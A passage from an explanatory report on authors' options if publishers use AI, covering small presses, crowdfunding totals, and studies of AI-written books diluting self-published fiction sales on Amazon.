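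A print-only deal wouldn't necessarily prevent invented quotations on the jacket, because the publisher would still produce it. The author would control the ebook's copy but would need a contract term to control the hardback's.

### Smaller presses and crowdfunding

A smaller press may be more willing to promise not to use AI. Kevin Duffy, founder of the British publisher Bluemoose Books, told the Cambridge researchers that the company was "AI free" and would put a stamp on its covers to show it. Smaller presses can also sell a lot of books. Publishers Weekly reported that Zando, an independent American publisher, publishes Brynne Weaver's bestselling Ruinous Love trilogy. But their authors usually give up some money and security. Burnett (2026), in *Axed Partum*, wrote that the small press Atthis Arts unexpectedly emailed her to say it was stopping her book's print run and returning the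 rights.

In crowdfunding, readers pay for a book before the author prints it, so their money does part of the job of an advance. Sanderson raised more than $41 million from over 185,000 people for four novels in 2022, according to Publishers Weekly. Other established authors have also done well:

- Cassandra Clare, who writes fantasy for young adults, raised $1,158,224 from 8,774 backers, or about $132 each, Publishers Weekly reported.
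- The romance writers Ali Hazelwood and Adriana Herrera passed $1 million in 2025 with an anthology of eight stories (Kickstarter's *The Romance Anthology That Hit Over 1 Million Dollars in Pledges* (2025)).

These sums are not profit, because the authors have to print and ship the books. They are also unusually large. Indie Author Magazine reported that more than 69,000 publishing projects on Kickstarter had raised more than $380 million since 2009, an average of about $5,500 each. The fantasy novelist NM Peterson raised $2,953 from 39 backers in a campaign that ended in January 2026, according to BackerKit.

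Sanderson stayed with his publisher, the Macmillan imprint Tor. It later issued its own editions of the four novels and has continued to publish bookshop editions of his crowdfunded books (Winter Is Coming's *Brandon Sanderson confirms release dates for his next two books in 2025*). He therefore earns more from his most devoted readers and still reaches people who buy novels in shops.

The closest precedent for leaving in protest is the children's author Cornelia Funke. She left her American and British publishers over editorial disagreements and self-published the third volume of her Mirrorworld series, according to Jane Friedman's *Children's Author Cornelia Funke Leaves Her US and UK Publishers*. None of these authors is known to have acted because a publisher used AI.

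### Competing with AI-written books

An author who self-publishes will probably sell mostly through Amazon, where monthly ebook releases rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to more than 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). Reimers and Waldfogel, the economists who did that research, found in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026) that books containing AI text made up more than half of the 2025 releases but attracted fewer readers than other books.

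Even so, they may be taking income from human authors. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels released since January 2023 and matched the novels to Amazon sales. In a fifth of them, more than 25 percent of the text appeared to be AI-generated. Those novels' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026.

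Chakrabarty and colleagues counted only pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales, so that they could compare older and newer books fairly. Among novels with no detected AI text, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35 percent in the eighth, which covers fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI text appeared latest in that genre and was least common there. This pattern suggests that AI-written books are taking sales from the others, but it doesn't prove it, because genres also go in and out of fashion. One of the Big Five supplied the sales data, and some of those companies are arguing in court that AI harms the book market.

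Human authors lost more ground in genres with many titles on Kindle Unlimited (now Kindle+), Amazon's subscription service, which pays authors by the page from a shared fund. The romance novelist Coral Hart has used AI to write 370 novels under 21 pen names since 2025, according to a Guardian article quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Hart said the algorithm favours authors who release at least one book a month. A novelist who takes a year over each book can't compete with that, so relying on subscription income would be risky for a bestselling author who leaves a traditional publisher. Kindle+ also requires authors to sell the ebook only through Amazon. Lefebvre (2026), in *From KU To Wide*, warns that most authors who leave the service won't immediately replace the income from other shops, even though his employer distributes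 books to those shops.

### Bestselling and first-time authors

A bestselling author has some protection from this competition, because readers search for the author's name instead of browsing. But some novelists told the Cambridge researchers that they had found books they hadn't written published under their names on Amazon. An author without a publisher would have to get such books removed on their own.

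Bestselling authors can also afford good freelancers and may have a mailing list of readers who will buy their next book whoever publishes it. But they have a larger advance to replace and more bookshop sales to lose, and their earlier novels normally stay with the old publisher until the rights revert to them. Many contracts give the publisher the first chance to make an offer for the next book.

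A first-time author has no such following. Replacing a $10,000 advance takes about 1,430 ebook sales, which is a lot for an unknown writer among 300,000 new releases a month. Many first-time authors have no offer from a publisher, so self-publishing may be their only way to get the book out. It can lead to a contract later. Publishers announced 66 fiction deals for self-published authors in 2025, though the pace slowed in 2026 (Write Your Next Chapter's *The Self-Publishing to Traditional Publisher Deal Surge of 2025* (2026)). These deals suggest that authors who have succeeded alone still think a publisher can help them.

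Bestselling authors can check their royalty statements to see whether leaving is likely to pay. If most of their sales are ebooks and most of those readers would follow them, they could earn more by self-publishing. If they sell mainly hardbacks in shops, they would probably earn less, and might do better to use their bargaining power to get contract terms on AI. If their contract allows it, they could crowdfund a novella or a special edition to find out how many readers will buy directly from them before they give up an advance.
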